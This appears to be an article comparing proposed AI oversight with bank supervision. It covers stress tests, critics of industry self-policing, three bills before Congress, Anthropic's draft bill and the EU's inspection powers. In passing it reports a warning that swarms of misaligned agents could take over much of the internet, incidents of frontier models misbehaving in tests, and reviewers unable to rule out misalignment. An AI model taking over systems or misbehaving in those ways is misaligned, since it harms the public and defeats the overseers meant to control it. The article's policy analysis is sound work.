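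Stress tests may be the best way around this, because a supervisor can base them on a crisis that has never happened. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A regulator could use that scenario to ask each developer how soon it would notice the swarm, who could stop it and which services would fail. The test's designers must resist pressure to choose comfortable assumptions, the flaw in UBS's tests before 2007.

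AI is easier to oversee than finance in some ways. A developer can save a copy of a model and put it through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, whereas nobody can rerun the markets of August 2007. There are also few frontier developers, so a national regulator would have far fewer firms to inspect than a bank supervisor does, though it would have no access to firms abroad.

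### Bank-style supervision and the bills in Congress

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks Amodei's comparison with bank examiners leaves out their main strength. In a CNBC interview relayed by 凤凰网, Hill said examiners can order a bank to drop a line of business, stop growing or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. The proposed AI evaluators can only investigate and report. If a company picks them, controls what they see and may ignore their advice, Hill said, the arrangement looks a lot like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without anyone's permission.

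Others want a public inspector. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that the United States gave an independent body the power to inspect nuclear plants and see proprietary information without waiting for a reactor to melt down, and should do the same for AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed the rules.

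The record of bank supervision gives sceptics considerable support. Hill conceded that examiners had failed to prevent major collapses, that critics often accused them of being too close to the banks, and that the cost of compliance favours large firms over new competitors. SEC staff knew about Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings but did not press it to reduce them. This is a strong argument against relying on access alone, but a weaker one against legal powers, since the SEC's main failure was not using the influence it had.

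Another objection is that the rules would not fit AI. Lawfare published the complaint that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so their definitions may miss the next generation of models. Banking had this problem too, but mortgages were still recognisable as mortgages in 2006. INSEAD Knowledge, though it favours regulation, warned that risk meters copied from finance could overlook the most important dangers, because nobody knows what an AI crisis looks like. It also expected AI to need broad principles more than detailed rules, because the field changes quickly.

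Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how closely they follow banking:

- The FRONTIER Act, by Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
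- The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which resembles a licence.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, like resident bank examiners. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that harm outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

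Approval before release would have missed the incidents that Anthropic reported in October, because those happened during tests and the company's own use. Resident evaluators could cover both, so the SAFE AI Act fits the known failures best. It would also depend most on finding enough skilled people willing to work for the government, a difficulty that critics of Basel II raised about bank supervisors in 2001.

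Anthropic's own proposals are weaker. Its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The company also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would also have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, but not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state rules. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state law.

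The standard of proof may matter more than any other detail in these bills. METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but they did not think the company's internal report was enough to confidently rule out misalignment. Such a model goes ahead if the government must prove danger, but is delayed if the developer must prove safety. The Basel rules of 1996 put the burden of proof on the bank when a backtest was inconclusive, but a bank whose model was mistakenly rejected only had to hold some extra capital. Delaying an AI model can cost its developer far more and can also deny people its benefits, so a regulator would need to set the threshold with more care.

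The EU has moved further than Congress. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its provisions would take 18 months to start. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in the six months between its February and August reports, so a law that refers to today's measures could be out of date before regulators carry out the first inspection.
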